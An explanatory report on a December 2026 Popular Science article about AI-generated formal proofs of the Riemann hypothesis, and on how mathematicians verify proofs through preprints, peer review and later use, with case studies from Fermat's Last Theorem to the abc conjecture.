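# The December 2026 Popular Science article on AI and how mathematicians verify proofs

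## What does the article say, and what does a reader need to know first?

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new one through logical steps. Verifying a proof means checking that every step holds. For most of the subject's history, people have done this by reading the proof. The author's colleagues read it first, then experts chosen by a journal, then anyone who wants to use the result. Computer programs can also check proofs written in a language they can process. In 2026, AI systems produced such proofs for some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

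*How do mathematicians verify a proof?* (Gibbons, 2026) describes for general readers how AI is affecting the older way of checking proofs. The rest of the headline reads, "Developments in AI are disrupting a centuries-old process." The article first ran in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and Popular Science republished it on 3 December 2026. It covers events of 20 November, so Gibbons finished it within two weeks.

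Courtney Gibbons is a mathematician at Hamilton College, a liberal arts college in New York State. She became a full professor there on 1 July 2026 and directs the data science program, according to Hamilton College's *2026 faculty promotions* (2026). Her staff page, Hamilton College's *Courtney Gibbons*, lists commutative algebra as her research field, along with science policy. She worked on AI policy as a fellow in the US Senate in 2022–23 and at the National Science Foundation the following year. Her listed interests include neither the Riemann hypothesis nor computer-checked proof. This hardly matters for her claims about how mathematicians work, since any active researcher can make them from experience. It matters more for her account of 20 November, which relies on press reports and announcements by the mathematicians involved.

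### The claims

The article opens with Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who had worked for over a decade on a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Masullo and his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, had spent months going over his proof and expected to need another year before making it public. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Masullo's manuscript then came out early. Gibbons adds that the announcement came shortly after Anthropic's initial public offering, and that Alpöge denies the timing was commercially motivated. She calls the decision not to wait longer "unusual".

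Gibbons writes that Alpöge had "proved the conjecture", which in context could mean either the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo's manuscript concerns the generalisation.

Gibbons then writes that mathematicians use proofs to show that something is true, but also include exposition, a paper that explains to the reader what the authors did and why the result holds. At a minimum, they expect the author to understand the argument. Alpöge's proof was different because it consisted of millions of lines of computer code. The code "worked when run", but Gibbons estimates that a person would need years to work out what the AI had done, why it worked and how it connected to the rest of mathematics.

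The headline makes the broader claim that AI is disrupting a centuries-old process, and the line beneath it makes another, that mathematics is "an inherently social and collaborative research discipline". Editors often write headlines and the lines beneath them, so the wording may not be her own. All the claims examined here come from the headline, that line and the article's opening paragraphs.

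### Conjectures, theorems and a short proof

The mathematician Melissa Lee, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, defines a conjecture as an "idea that some mathematicians believe is true" but that no one has been able to prove or disprove. Some conjectures turn out to be false. Ott-Heinrich Keller set out the Jacobian conjecture in 1939, and it remained unsettled until 2026, when Alpöge posted a counterexample, a single formula found with an Anthropic model.

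Once a conjecture has been proved, it becomes a theorem, and other mathematicians may use it in their own proofs. *The Role of Writing in the Teaching of Mathematics (Part 1)* describes proof-writing as showing that new theorems are true on the basis of existing theorems and axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. An error in one theorem can therefore undermine every later result that depends on it, which is a large part of why checking matters.

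A very old example shows what a checker does. The theorem is that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it.

1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Squaring both sides gives a² = 2b².
3. So a² is even, and therefore a is even. Write a = 2c.
4. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even as well.
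5. Now a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts line 1. Hence √2 is irrational.

The reader asks what justifies each line. Line 1 relies on the fact that any fraction can be reduced to lowest terms. The proof omits the reason, which is that every cancellation makes the denominator smaller, and a positive whole number can shrink only so many times. Line 2 is routine algebra.

Line 3 goes from "a² is even" to "a is even" without giving a reason, so the reader has to supply one. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is also odd, so only an even number can have an even square. Line 4 uses the same fact for b, again without explanation. Line 5 relies on a rule of logic that an assumption is false if it leads to a contradiction.

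A careful reader will also test the argument on a case where it should fail. The square root of 4 is 2, a whole number, so the same proof with 4 in place of 2 must break somewhere, and it does so at line 3. If a² = 4b², then a² is a multiple of 4, but a need not be. For example, 2² is a multiple of 4, but 2 is not. The proof works for 2 because 2 is prime, and a prime that divides a square must also divide the number squared. The argument therefore also works for 3, 5 and every other prime, which someone could fail to notice even after confirming all five lines.

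### Informal and formal proofs

The five lines above are an informal proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that aims to convince a trained reader and leaves out routine steps. Nearly all published proofs are informal. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe mathematicians' proofs as "often incomplete, saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps", and as dependent on background that the community shares. They add that small mistakes are fairly common. Any trained reader can fill the gaps in the square-root proof in a minute, but filling one gap in a hundred-page research paper may take an expert days.

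A formal proof has no gaps. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition David Hilbert formulated about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in a formal language. Each Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A statement is provable if it is the last entry of such a list.

Line 3 of the square-root proof shows the difference. If the list already contains "a² is even" and "if a² is even, then a is even", the next entry may be "a is even". The second of those statements needs its own derivation earlier in the list, which the informal proof skipped. Including such steps makes the formal version of even a short argument much longer, but checking it takes no knowledge of numbers. A machine can do it by comparing each entry with the axioms and the earlier entries.

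Programs called proof assistants do this work. They are programming languages for writing proofs that a computer can read. According to Asterisk's *Automating Math*, they check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Alpöge wrote his proof with Claude in Lean, one of these languages.

### Papers, referees and exposition

A mathematician with a new proof normally writes a paper. Many authors first post the paper publicly as a preprint, usually on the arXiv server, before any journal has reviewed it. Before deciding whether to publish a promising submission, a journal's editors send it to one or more referees, experts who judge whether the paper is correct, new and interesting.

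Some results never get that far. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives two examples from his own career as a mathematician. He never submitted the preprint containing what he considers his second-best theorem. He announced his best one in an informal remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk, and never wrote down the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but he now thinks that by claiming the result he removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. Alpöge's result does have a complete formal proof, but that claim also came without a paper explaining it.

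That missing paper is what Gibbons means by exposition, writing that explains what the author proved, how and why, so that others can understand and reuse it. *Some Remarks on Writing Mathematical Proofs*, a guide on a University of Washington site, treats motivation as an essential part of exposition. Motivation covers how someone might have been led to the ideas, why one might expect the theorem to be true, why the proof has its structure and how the result may be used later. For the square root of 2, a good expositor would point out that the proof depends on 2 being prime. The proof is valid without that remark, but a reader who wants to extend the theorem to other numbers needs it.

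Exposition also helps with checking. In *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians*, Sørensen, Andersen and Johansen followed a doctoral student and his supervisor who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft of a paper. Much of their revision was to fit the paper to its intended readers. They also wrote the final version to support two types of validation of its proofs, and a reader could easily switch between them. This counts against treating the prose as decoration added after the real work, though a study of one paper cannot show how common the practice is.

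Mathematicians also value better explanations of results they already know are true. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl said that when a proof does not explain its conclusion, mathematicians look for one that does. She said people win almost as much acclaim for reproving old theorems as for proving new ones.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where this function equals zero has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. If his conjecture is true, that error is about as small as it can be.

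Masullo's manuscript is about the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. The zeta function belongs to that family, so a proof of the generalised version would also prove the original. Many number theory papers prove theorems by assuming one of the two hypotheses, and a proof of that hypothesis would remove the condition. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named the Riemann hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Pagel notes that each carries $1 million for a verified solution. De Toffoli and Duede report that many regard the Riemann hypothesis as the most important problem in mathematics.

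### What the claims leave to settle

Several of Gibbons's claims, including the "centuries-old process," are matters of fact. Scientific American's *Mathematicians’ Newest Assistants Are Artificially Intelligent* similarly says mathematicians have built proofs "line by careful line" for centuries, but that describes how people write proofs, not how they check them. A reader needs to know how long journals and referees have been checking proofs, and what besides a referee's approval leads experts to rely on a result. If published proofs are as full of gaps as De Toffoli and Duede maintain, a reader also needs to know how many serious errors the people who read those proofs miss.

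A reader also needs to know what it means that the code "worked when run". A computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but someone still has to establish that the last line of the code expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The events of 20 November need a fuller account too, including what each side released and whether the timing was as unusual as Gibbons thinks.

"Disrupting" is a claim about scale, so a single proof cannot settle it, even if the problem is famous. OpenAI's publication of 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October 2026 is more direct evidence. So is the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which protests a Caltech event for solving open problems with AI and complains that companies leave mathematicians to verify such results without pay or credit. How much of this material can people check, and what are they changing to cope with it?

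Her claim that mathematicians expect an author to understand the argument is the hardest to test. If that understanding is a condition of accepting a result, Alpöge's proof did not meet it on the day it appeared. But the expectation may instead be a standard of good conduct, in which case a correct proof still counts as a proof even if its author doesn't understand it.

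## How does a proof come to be accepted?

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume observed that no mathematician fully trusts a proof on first finding it. Confidence grows each time the author rechecks the argument, grows further when friends approve, and is greatest with "the universal assent and applauses of the learned world". Andrew Granville, a number theorist who edits several journals, quotes the passage in *Accepted proofs* (2023) and argues that mathematicians still work to much the same standard.

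A proof is accepted when the relevant experts treat its result as established and build on it. No single person or body grants acceptance. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the path from open problem to settled theorem into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it enters the standard theory that students learn. He writes that only the first stage was ever an explicit goal of the community, and that the later work earns less prestige.

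The best evidence on peer review, the middle stage of this process, comes from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024). Christian Greiffenhagen, a social scientist at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, conducted 87 interviews with editors of mathematics journals and 8 with publishers' staff. He also collected 120 short opinions on whether papers were important, 100 technical reports on whether they were correct, and 50 emails. The sample leans towards prestigious journals. He had no access to any journal's archive, so he saw only the documents his interviewees chose to share. The study is good evidence of what editors expect and what referees write, but it cannot show how often referees miss errors.

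### Before a journal sees the paper

The author checks the proof first and has the most at stake. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author mainly responsible for correctness. One put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%, aware that the total was over 100%. Editors disapproved of junior mathematicians who hesitate to use their own theorem until a journal has accepted it, since authors who won't vouch for a result can hardly expect others to. Authors also have a reputation to protect, because experts remember who writes sloppy papers and some warn editors.

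Authors also find more of the errors in their papers than anyone else does, according to one editor, though sometimes very late. Another interviewee had withdrawn a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after reading the galley proofs and finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The errors that authors miss tend to be in steps they consider obvious, which is why a second reader helps.

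That reader is often a colleague. Masullo spent months at this stage, going over his manuscript with his former adviser, Conrad. A colleague interested in the problem may also test the argument. Granville describes doing this after James Maynard told him about a step in Maynard's work on gaps between prime numbers. The proof needed a polynomial in 105 variables, of degree at most 11, for which a certain quantity was greater than 4. Granville had thought about similar questions for years and doubted the figure. He followed Maynard's method and got the same answer, then tried variations on it because he worried that such persuasive writing might hide a mistake.

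A talk reaches more experts but tests the proof less thoroughly. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, he had three hours to present seven years of work to an audience that included many of the leading experts. Granville, who was there, recalls a well-organised sketch. Listeners could judge that the steps were feasible but could not check the details, which later turned out to contain a serious gap. Greiffenhagen cites research by Barany and MacKenzie, who found that most people at ordinary seminars also followed the general argument and the main techniques but had little interest in every detail. The speaker learns whether the plan sounds right to people who know which approaches have failed before.

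The next step is the preprint. Beckenbach, Hulek and Teschke (2024), who work with the mathematical database zbMATH Open, report that more than a third of recent mathematical publications also have a version on arXiv. The share exceeds half in several core areas and is about 80% in algebraic geometry. arXiv's moderators and endorsement system screen submissions for relevance and formal standards, but nobody referees them. zbMATH Open has added slightly more than 200,000 preprints that had no published version in its index.

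Checking a preprint is voluntary and open to anyone. Many mathematicians receive a daily alert listing new papers in their subjects, and they read the ones they might use. A preprint on a popular problem can therefore get more scrutiny in a week than it would get from a journal, while others may never get a careful reading.

### Choosing the referee

The most prestigious journals often judge a paper's importance and its correctness separately. Editors first ask several senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on its importance. They ask someone, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs only if those opinions are favourable. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that older referees skip the proof of a lemma, a minor result used to prove the main one, if they can see how to prove it themselves. Another, whom Greiffenhagen describes as very famous, gives quick opinions but no longer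 referees papers.

Usually only one person checks a paper's proofs, because editors told Greiffenhagen that the work takes too much effort to duplicate. They use more than one checker for especially noteworthy results and for papers that combine several fields and need an expert in each. Editors may have few people to choose from, since perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details of some papers. Some editors ask the author to suggest someone who has read the paper carefully, because they regard correctness as nearly objective, but they would not let that person judge the paper's importance.

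Such a small pool creates conflicts of interest. Granville says experts in a narrow field meet regularly and are often collaborators, competitors or both. Some become very picky when others write on their favourite topic. As an editor, he looks for reviewers who are generous towards newcomers but hold themselves to high standards. He sees no way to replace experts with neutral outsiders, because anyone who learned enough to follow a leading paper would have become an expert.

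Referees are volunteers and, as Tao notes, get little credit, but they have some reasons to take the work seriously. A referee who wants to use a new technique has to understand it anyway, so editors find it easier to recruit for a very good paper. At a top journal, leading figures in the field will also read the report and judge the referee by it. These incentives are weaker for routine papers, and several editors thought that refereeing barely happens at lower-ranked journals. One editor disagreed, saying that these journals often ask people who receive fewer requests and so have more time.

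### What the referee checks

Referees seldom read a proof line by line. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they first look for the outline of the argument, then separate the steps they could carry out themselves from those they could not, and spend their time on the latter. An expert often knows in advance where the difficulty must lie. One interviewee said he would open a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, because he had thought about the problem and knew where "the action" had to be.

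Other signs prompt a closer look. A theorem may seem too strong, or the method too weak to prove it. A small lemma may not fit with what the referee knows from other papers. A careful author may suddenly become vague. Steps that look plausible get much less attention. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and found it excellent, then admitted to simply believing the second part because it was very plausible.

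The author's name affects how closely the referee checks the proof. Most mathematics journals use single-blind review, in which the referee knows who wrote the paper but the author does not know who refereed it. Mathematicians with a long record of sound work get some benefit of the doubt, though less when writing outside their usual area, and new PhDs get little. One editor defended this by saying that the process would break down if every paper received as much scrutiny as a beginner's.

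A top journal asked Granville to referee a 104-page paper that built on several hundred pages of other recent work. It took him weeks, even though he is an expert in the field and trusted the authors' technical skill enough not to check every detail. He defends skipping details because much of a research paper consists of more or less standard arguments. An expert recognises them and can concentrate on the point where the new proof departs from earlier ones.

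Expertise also helps with an error that a line-by-line reader can easily miss. An author may state an assumption near the start of a paper and apply it throughout without repeating it in each theorem. Someone who later quotes one of those theorems word for word can use it where the assumption fails. A non-expert who looks up the theorem will find that the quotation matches, but an expert is more likely to sense that the result cannot hold so generally.

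Editors differ on how much checking they want. In a survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check all the details of a proof. Guidelines from the American Mathematical Society require a referee to be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy. In the reports Greiffenhagen collected, some referees certify that everything is correct, others admit that they did not check every step, and some comment only on the first half of a paper. An editor who has already held a submission for months may publish it anyway. In *How to referee a math paper*, Rowland (2024) writes that after refereeing more than 90 papers, he felt he had done a bad job on most of them. Authors spend months on their theorems, and he can spare a few days or, more realistically, hours.

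### When the referee gets stuck

Nearly every referee report lists typos and trivial slips. The editors say mistakes that destroy a result are rare at this stage. More often, the referee cannot see why a step follows. Such a gap is hard to judge, because every informal proof leaves things out on purpose. One report in Greiffenhagen's collection even asked for a shorter paper, since other publications already explained many of the methods.

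With some gaps, the referee believes the argument but wants more of it written out to save readers work. Other gaps are more serious because the referee has tried to supply the missing reasoning and failed. One referee warned that a main result of the paper would fail if the author could not justify a particular step. Even when a referee cannot fill a gap, the fault may be the referee's. Another wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" An editor described the typical mistake as a miracle that takes the argument from line three to line four.

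The author then tries to fill the gap. Often a clearer paragraph is enough. Sometimes the repair forces changes elsewhere and creates new gaps, and patience runs out after two or three rounds. One editor told a referee to apply a three-strikes rule. If the referee still could not tell whether the result was true by then, the journal would stop considering the paper. Authors who cannot repair a proof may withdraw it.

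Occasionally a referee can't point to a specific error, but the author has no further explanation that the referee will accept. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that both believed was wrong, and they had not found the mistake. Another editor kept asking for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies, until someone from the field explained at a party that people doubted the result but had not yet found an error. The editor could not have learned this from the published literature, so an outsider who relies on it can miss what specialists already suspect.

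### After publication

One editor told Greiffenhagen that "being published in a journal is not a certificate for correctness", and others said much the same. They still valued peer review, and the study's main finding is that it "adds a bit of certainty". Peer review improves the writing, and it means at least one person besides the author has probably read the paper with some care. Almost all the interviewees trusted published papers more than preprints, and some journals refuse a paper that depends on a result no journal has accepted.

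These opinions come from journal editors, who have reason to think well of their journals. But the editors did not exaggerate what referees achieve, and several said without being asked that the system was under strain. Their modest claim also fits how referees describe their work, since checking the difficult steps and trusting the rest can make an error less likely but cannot rule it out.

People who want to use the theorem check it further. They apply it to a new case or try to prove it by another method, and if something impossible follows, they look for the mistake. This finds errors that referees miss, but mostly in papers that people need, so an error in a paper that nobody uses may stay there indefinitely. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow for this slow testing by requiring publication in a peer-reviewed journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among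 mathematicians before a Millennium Prize is awarded.

Users also improve proofs. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof relied on a computer to deal with 1,478 configurations, and Granville describes its 487-step procedure as hard to verify. In 1996 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas followed the same overall plan with 633 configurations and a 32-step procedure. A strong mathematician in the area could check that procedure in a day or two, and Granville says no serious mathematician then doubted the theorem.

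Tao calls the last stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it. He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. It can last a very long time because old work stays in use. EMS Newsletter (2017) analysed about 11 million references and reported that the average age of the work mathematicians cite was growing. Teachers and textbook writers have a strong reason to simplify, because they must explain every step to people who do not already believe it.

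### Granville's case for robust proofs

Experts accept proofs that nobody has checked in full, according to Granville, because they judge the plan more than the details. He calls a proof robust if its main ideas would survive the discovery of a flaw. Experienced researchers constantly find small errors in their own drafts and fix them easily, so they expect minor errors in other people's work to be just as fixable. Many referees therefore list corrections and say they do not need to see the paper again.

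His example of a plan that held up is the Bloch–Kato conjecture, a deep problem in algebra. Vladimir Voevodsky proposed a strategy for proving it in 1996, and mathematicians completed the proof in 2011. They proved some parts of the strategy and discarded others, for which Markus Rost and Chuck Weibel supplied notable replacements. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important class of algebraic structures, took a much larger team. Michael Aschbacher, one of its senior participants, has sometimes believed the proof was complete and sometimes not. He has always been certain that it contained minor errors, but he trusted the plan throughout.

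Granville calls accepted proofs "culturally robust" because a particular community, with its own training and habits, decides which details are safe to omit. That can make the community slow to recognise something new. The London Mathematical Society rejected a paper by Louis Mordell that contained one of the most famous conjectures in number theory, and the Cambridge Philosophical Society later accepted it. By contrast, Granville cites Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician of 57 who announced a breakthrough on gaps between primes in 2013. Experts hesitated to start reading such a difficult manuscript by a stranger, but they quickly recognised its quality once they did.

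The argument explains well why skipping details is usually reasonable. It gives less assurance that a particular proof is correct, because readers can wrongly judge a plan to be robust, as they did in some cases Granville describes. People are also more likely to remember long-running projects that succeeded than those that failed. His examples show that a good plan can succeed despite many local errors, but not how often the plans experts trust do.

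### Months of waiting, hours of reading

Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent an average of about eight to ten hours refereeing a paper, compared with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines. Some had spent 50 hours, and one recalled doing nothing else for six weeks. Mathematics also has the longest gap between posting a preprint and publishing the paper in a journal, at more than a year, compared with less than half a year in physics.

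Recent figures vary widely between journals. The table combines figures from the Journal de l'École polytechnique's *Statistics for the papers submitted in 2024* (2025), Communications in Mathematics' *Statistics*, and the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025), which covers two of the society's journals.

| Journal | Period | Submission to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Journal of the London Mathematical Society | 2023 | 321 days |
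| Journal of the London Mathematical Society | 2025, part of year | 265 days |
| Journal de l'École polytechnique | papers submitted in 2024 | 9 months on average, from 2 to 17 |
| Communications in Mathematics | 2025 | 102 days (median) |
| Communications in Mathematics | 2026, part of year | 96 days (median) |

The French average will probably rise, since it covers 19 accepted papers and referees were still evaluating another 26 in August 2025. Many journals reject papers much faster than they accept them, so the time to a first decision is a misleading measure of how long checking takes. At the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, the median for that time was only 38 days in 2025.

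People in the field explain the delays differently. Beckenbach and colleagues attribute them mainly to thorough peer review. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* gives another reason, which is that mathematicians do not usually consider their research time-sensitive. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), a proposal for an open archive with signed reviews, attributes much of the delay to overhead, including editors searching for referees, referees postponing, successive rounds of revision and a production queue.

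Overhead probably accounts for more of the delay for a typical paper, since ten hours of reading take up very little of nine months, even allowing for a second round. The London Mathematical Society also shortened its delays by dividing a shared editorial board into seven sections and letting each section editor accept papers. At the *Journal*, the time within which 90% of accepted papers received their decision fell by more than 200 days. Thoroughness matters more for the hardest papers, where a referee may need weeks of uninterrupted work and has to fit them around other duties. Editors have long planned for such delays. Under rules that the American Mathematical Society (2005) adopted for its journals, an editor who has not reached a decision after 12 months must write to the author to explain the delay and offer the option of withdrawing the paper.

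The same statistics indicate the reviewing workload. The Journal de l'École polytechnique received 106 submissions in 2024, requested 300 quick opinions and detailed reports, and got 250. It therefore received an average of more than two evaluations per submission, including the many papers it did not accept. At that rate, a mathematician who submits two papers a year without co-authors receives nearly five evaluations and would have to write as many to keep the system in balance. Communications in Mathematics handled 96 articles in 2025 and requested 334 reviews that year.

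Editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed for an article first published in 2023 complained of "too many papers, not enough referees." A few thought the system was collapsing, but more said it still worked. The shortage therefore began before AI systems could write research-level proofs.

### How old is the process?

Greek mathematicians were presenting proofs for others to examine by the time of Euclid, around 300 BC, so parts of the process are far older than the "centuries-old" in the headline on Gibbons's article suggests. Even Euclid's first proposition has a gap. It constructs a triangle from two circles and assumes that they meet, which, as Granville notes, Euclid's axioms do not justify. Nearly three centuries ago, Hume described friends and then the learned world judging a proof, without mentioning journals or referees.

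The first learned journals, the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London, began in 1665. Refereeing came later. Greiffenhagen cites a study by Sloan Despeaux of referees' reports on mathematical papers submitted to the Royal Society of London between 1832 and 1900. The referees sometimes weighed the author's status as well as the mathematics. Because the reports come from a single society, they don't show when refereeing became normal elsewhere. During the nineteenth century, journals also largely stopped printing anonymous contributions, which made named authors answerable for their claims.

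The rules for accepting a proof have kept changing. Mathematicians proved theorems for centuries without feeling any need to define a proof. An explicit account of what counts as one emerged from a crisis in the foundations of mathematics that Tao dates to roughly 1900–1930. In the 1970s the American Mathematical Society tried hiding authors' names from referees but dropped the idea after passionate objections. It introduced the practice at two journals in 2022. The preprint in its present form dates from 1991, when the arXiv server opened.

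"Centuries-old" is therefore accurate for the practice of showing a proof to other mathematicians and waiting for them to agree. It is also fair for journals, and just about fair for refereeing at the Royal Society. It does not describe today's process, in which a mathematician first posts a paper online and a single referee reports on it months later.

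## How well does checking by people catch errors?

Most journals ask one referee to check a proof, who usually concentrates on the difficult steps. Experts have caught some serious errors within months but missed others, published in leading journals, for years. They still disagree about one famous claim. The best-documented cases involve famous problems, which attract far more readers than an ordinary paper, so they show how well people check proofs when they try hardest.

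### Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637 and added that he had a proof, which he never gave. Many others also thought they had a proof. There were 621 incorrect attempts in the first year of a prize competition that began in 1908, according to a short history that Anthropic published with its own work on the problem.

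Wiles gave his three lectures in June 1993, and several mathematicians then began checking the proof intensively. Two months later, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles had to withdraw his claim. He spent a year repairing the proof, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded earlier would close the gap. The 129-page proof was published in May 1995 and took months of painstaking work to verify, according to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

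According to Granville, experts had believed the 1993 announcement partly because of Wiles's reputation, since nobody knew of a serious mistake in his earlier work. The theorem was true, but the 1993 proof had a gap that only a close reading of one step revealed. Few papers get several expert checkers, or an author who can spend a year on one gap. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete formal proof based on a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so a computer has now verified the theorem as well.

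### The Poincaré conjecture

In 1904, Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman answered yes in three preprints that he posted on arXiv between November 2002 and July 2003. They totaled 68 pages and left out many details, and he never submitted them to a journal.

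In 2006, three pairs of mathematicians released accounts that filled in the details missing from Perelman's preprints: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. Morgan and Tian's became a book of more than 500 pages. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, but no problems that Perelman's own methods could not correct.

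This check was much more thorough than ordinary refereeing, because the checkers had to produce a full proof themselves. It took about three years and still left a mistake. In 2015 Abbas Bahri found a counterexample to a statement in Morgan and Tian's book, and they published a correction. The error did not cast doubt on the Poincaré conjecture itself, but it had been in print for eight years in a book written to supply the details.

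### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that split the problem into many cases and used a computer to settle them. Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that after four years, a panel of 12 referees reported they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's top journals, published it in 2005. The unabridged version had 339 pages and came with about 3 gigabytes of computer files.

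Hales then set out to produce a formal proof. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FormaTheoria* that the project lasted from 2003 to 2014 and took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. The project succeeded, so the referees' confidence in the theorem was justified. Because it followed a revised plan of the proof, it did not certify every line of the original text.

The referees' figure of 99% was how confident they felt, and nobody could have calculated it from past cases. The referees were still candid, since they said which part they could not check. Twelve experts had worked on the proof for four years, and more referees would not have made the calculations easier to check by hand.

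### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30, and c is slightly larger than r. The conjecture is that c is seldom much larger than r. More exactly, for any ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > r¹⁺ᵋ.

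In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof in four preprints totalling about 500 pages. He had built a new theory with its own vocabulary and, Granville reports, turned down experts' requests to explain it in more standard terms. He told them that he had defined everything clearly and that they had a responsibility to study it from first principles. Most of those qualified to judge the proof were unwilling to set aside their own research to check it.

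People nevertheless found problems. In 2012 Vesselin Dimitrov described an infinite set of counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth preprint, assuming two standard conjectures. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces his commentary. Mochizuki weakened the claim slightly so that the counterexamples no longer applied. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix travelled to Kyoto to discuss a step called Corollary 3.12, which they could not follow. They concluded that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory.

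A journal published the proof anyway. Mochizuki was its editor in chief, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (Yirka, 2020). Most experts still do not accept the result. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He sees a gap in an earlier theorem that Mochizuki relied on, and offers his own theory, which includes Mochizuki's as a special case. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes plans to write the argument in Lean, partly to communicate it. His April progress report had only "skeletal" code for the disputed step.

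In Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, Granville says the best verification mathematicians have is for many people to look at a proof from different perspectives. That requires an author who will explain it to them. Scholze and Stix found a doubtful step and asked about it, as referees are supposed to do. When the author rejected their objection, the community had no procedure for settling the disagreement, and the journal's approval did not settle it either.

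### The finite simple groups

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too large for any one person to have checked all of it. About 100 mathematicians contributed to it over several decades, in hundreds of papers and books. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives its length as more than ten thousand pages.

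Mathematicians announced the classification in the early 1980s, but the proof was incomplete. The quasithin case remained a gap until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with a two-volume work in 2004. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later supplied another omitted case. Neither addition to the proof added a group to the list. Other mathematicians relied on the classification throughout, and several recent theorems in the *Annals* depend on it.

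A referee can check the argument in one paper without noticing that no paper covers a certain case. Catching such a gap requires keeping track of how hundreds of papers fit together, and the people able to do this are mostly those who built the proof. A continuing project aims to rewrite the proof as a more coherent series of volumes. Nie and colleagues have used AI to produce formal proofs of several major components in about seven months, but most of the classification still has no formal proof.

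### Errors in published papers

The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found serious mistakes in his own published work. One was in a 1993 paper that several groups had studied in seminars. He found it only around 2000, when he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was checking every step. A key lemma was false, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications.

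Another mistake was in a paper Voevodsky wrote with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson found a counterexample, but Granville writes that Voevodsky took 15 years to acknowledge the mistake because he wanted to find out where his intuition had gone wrong.

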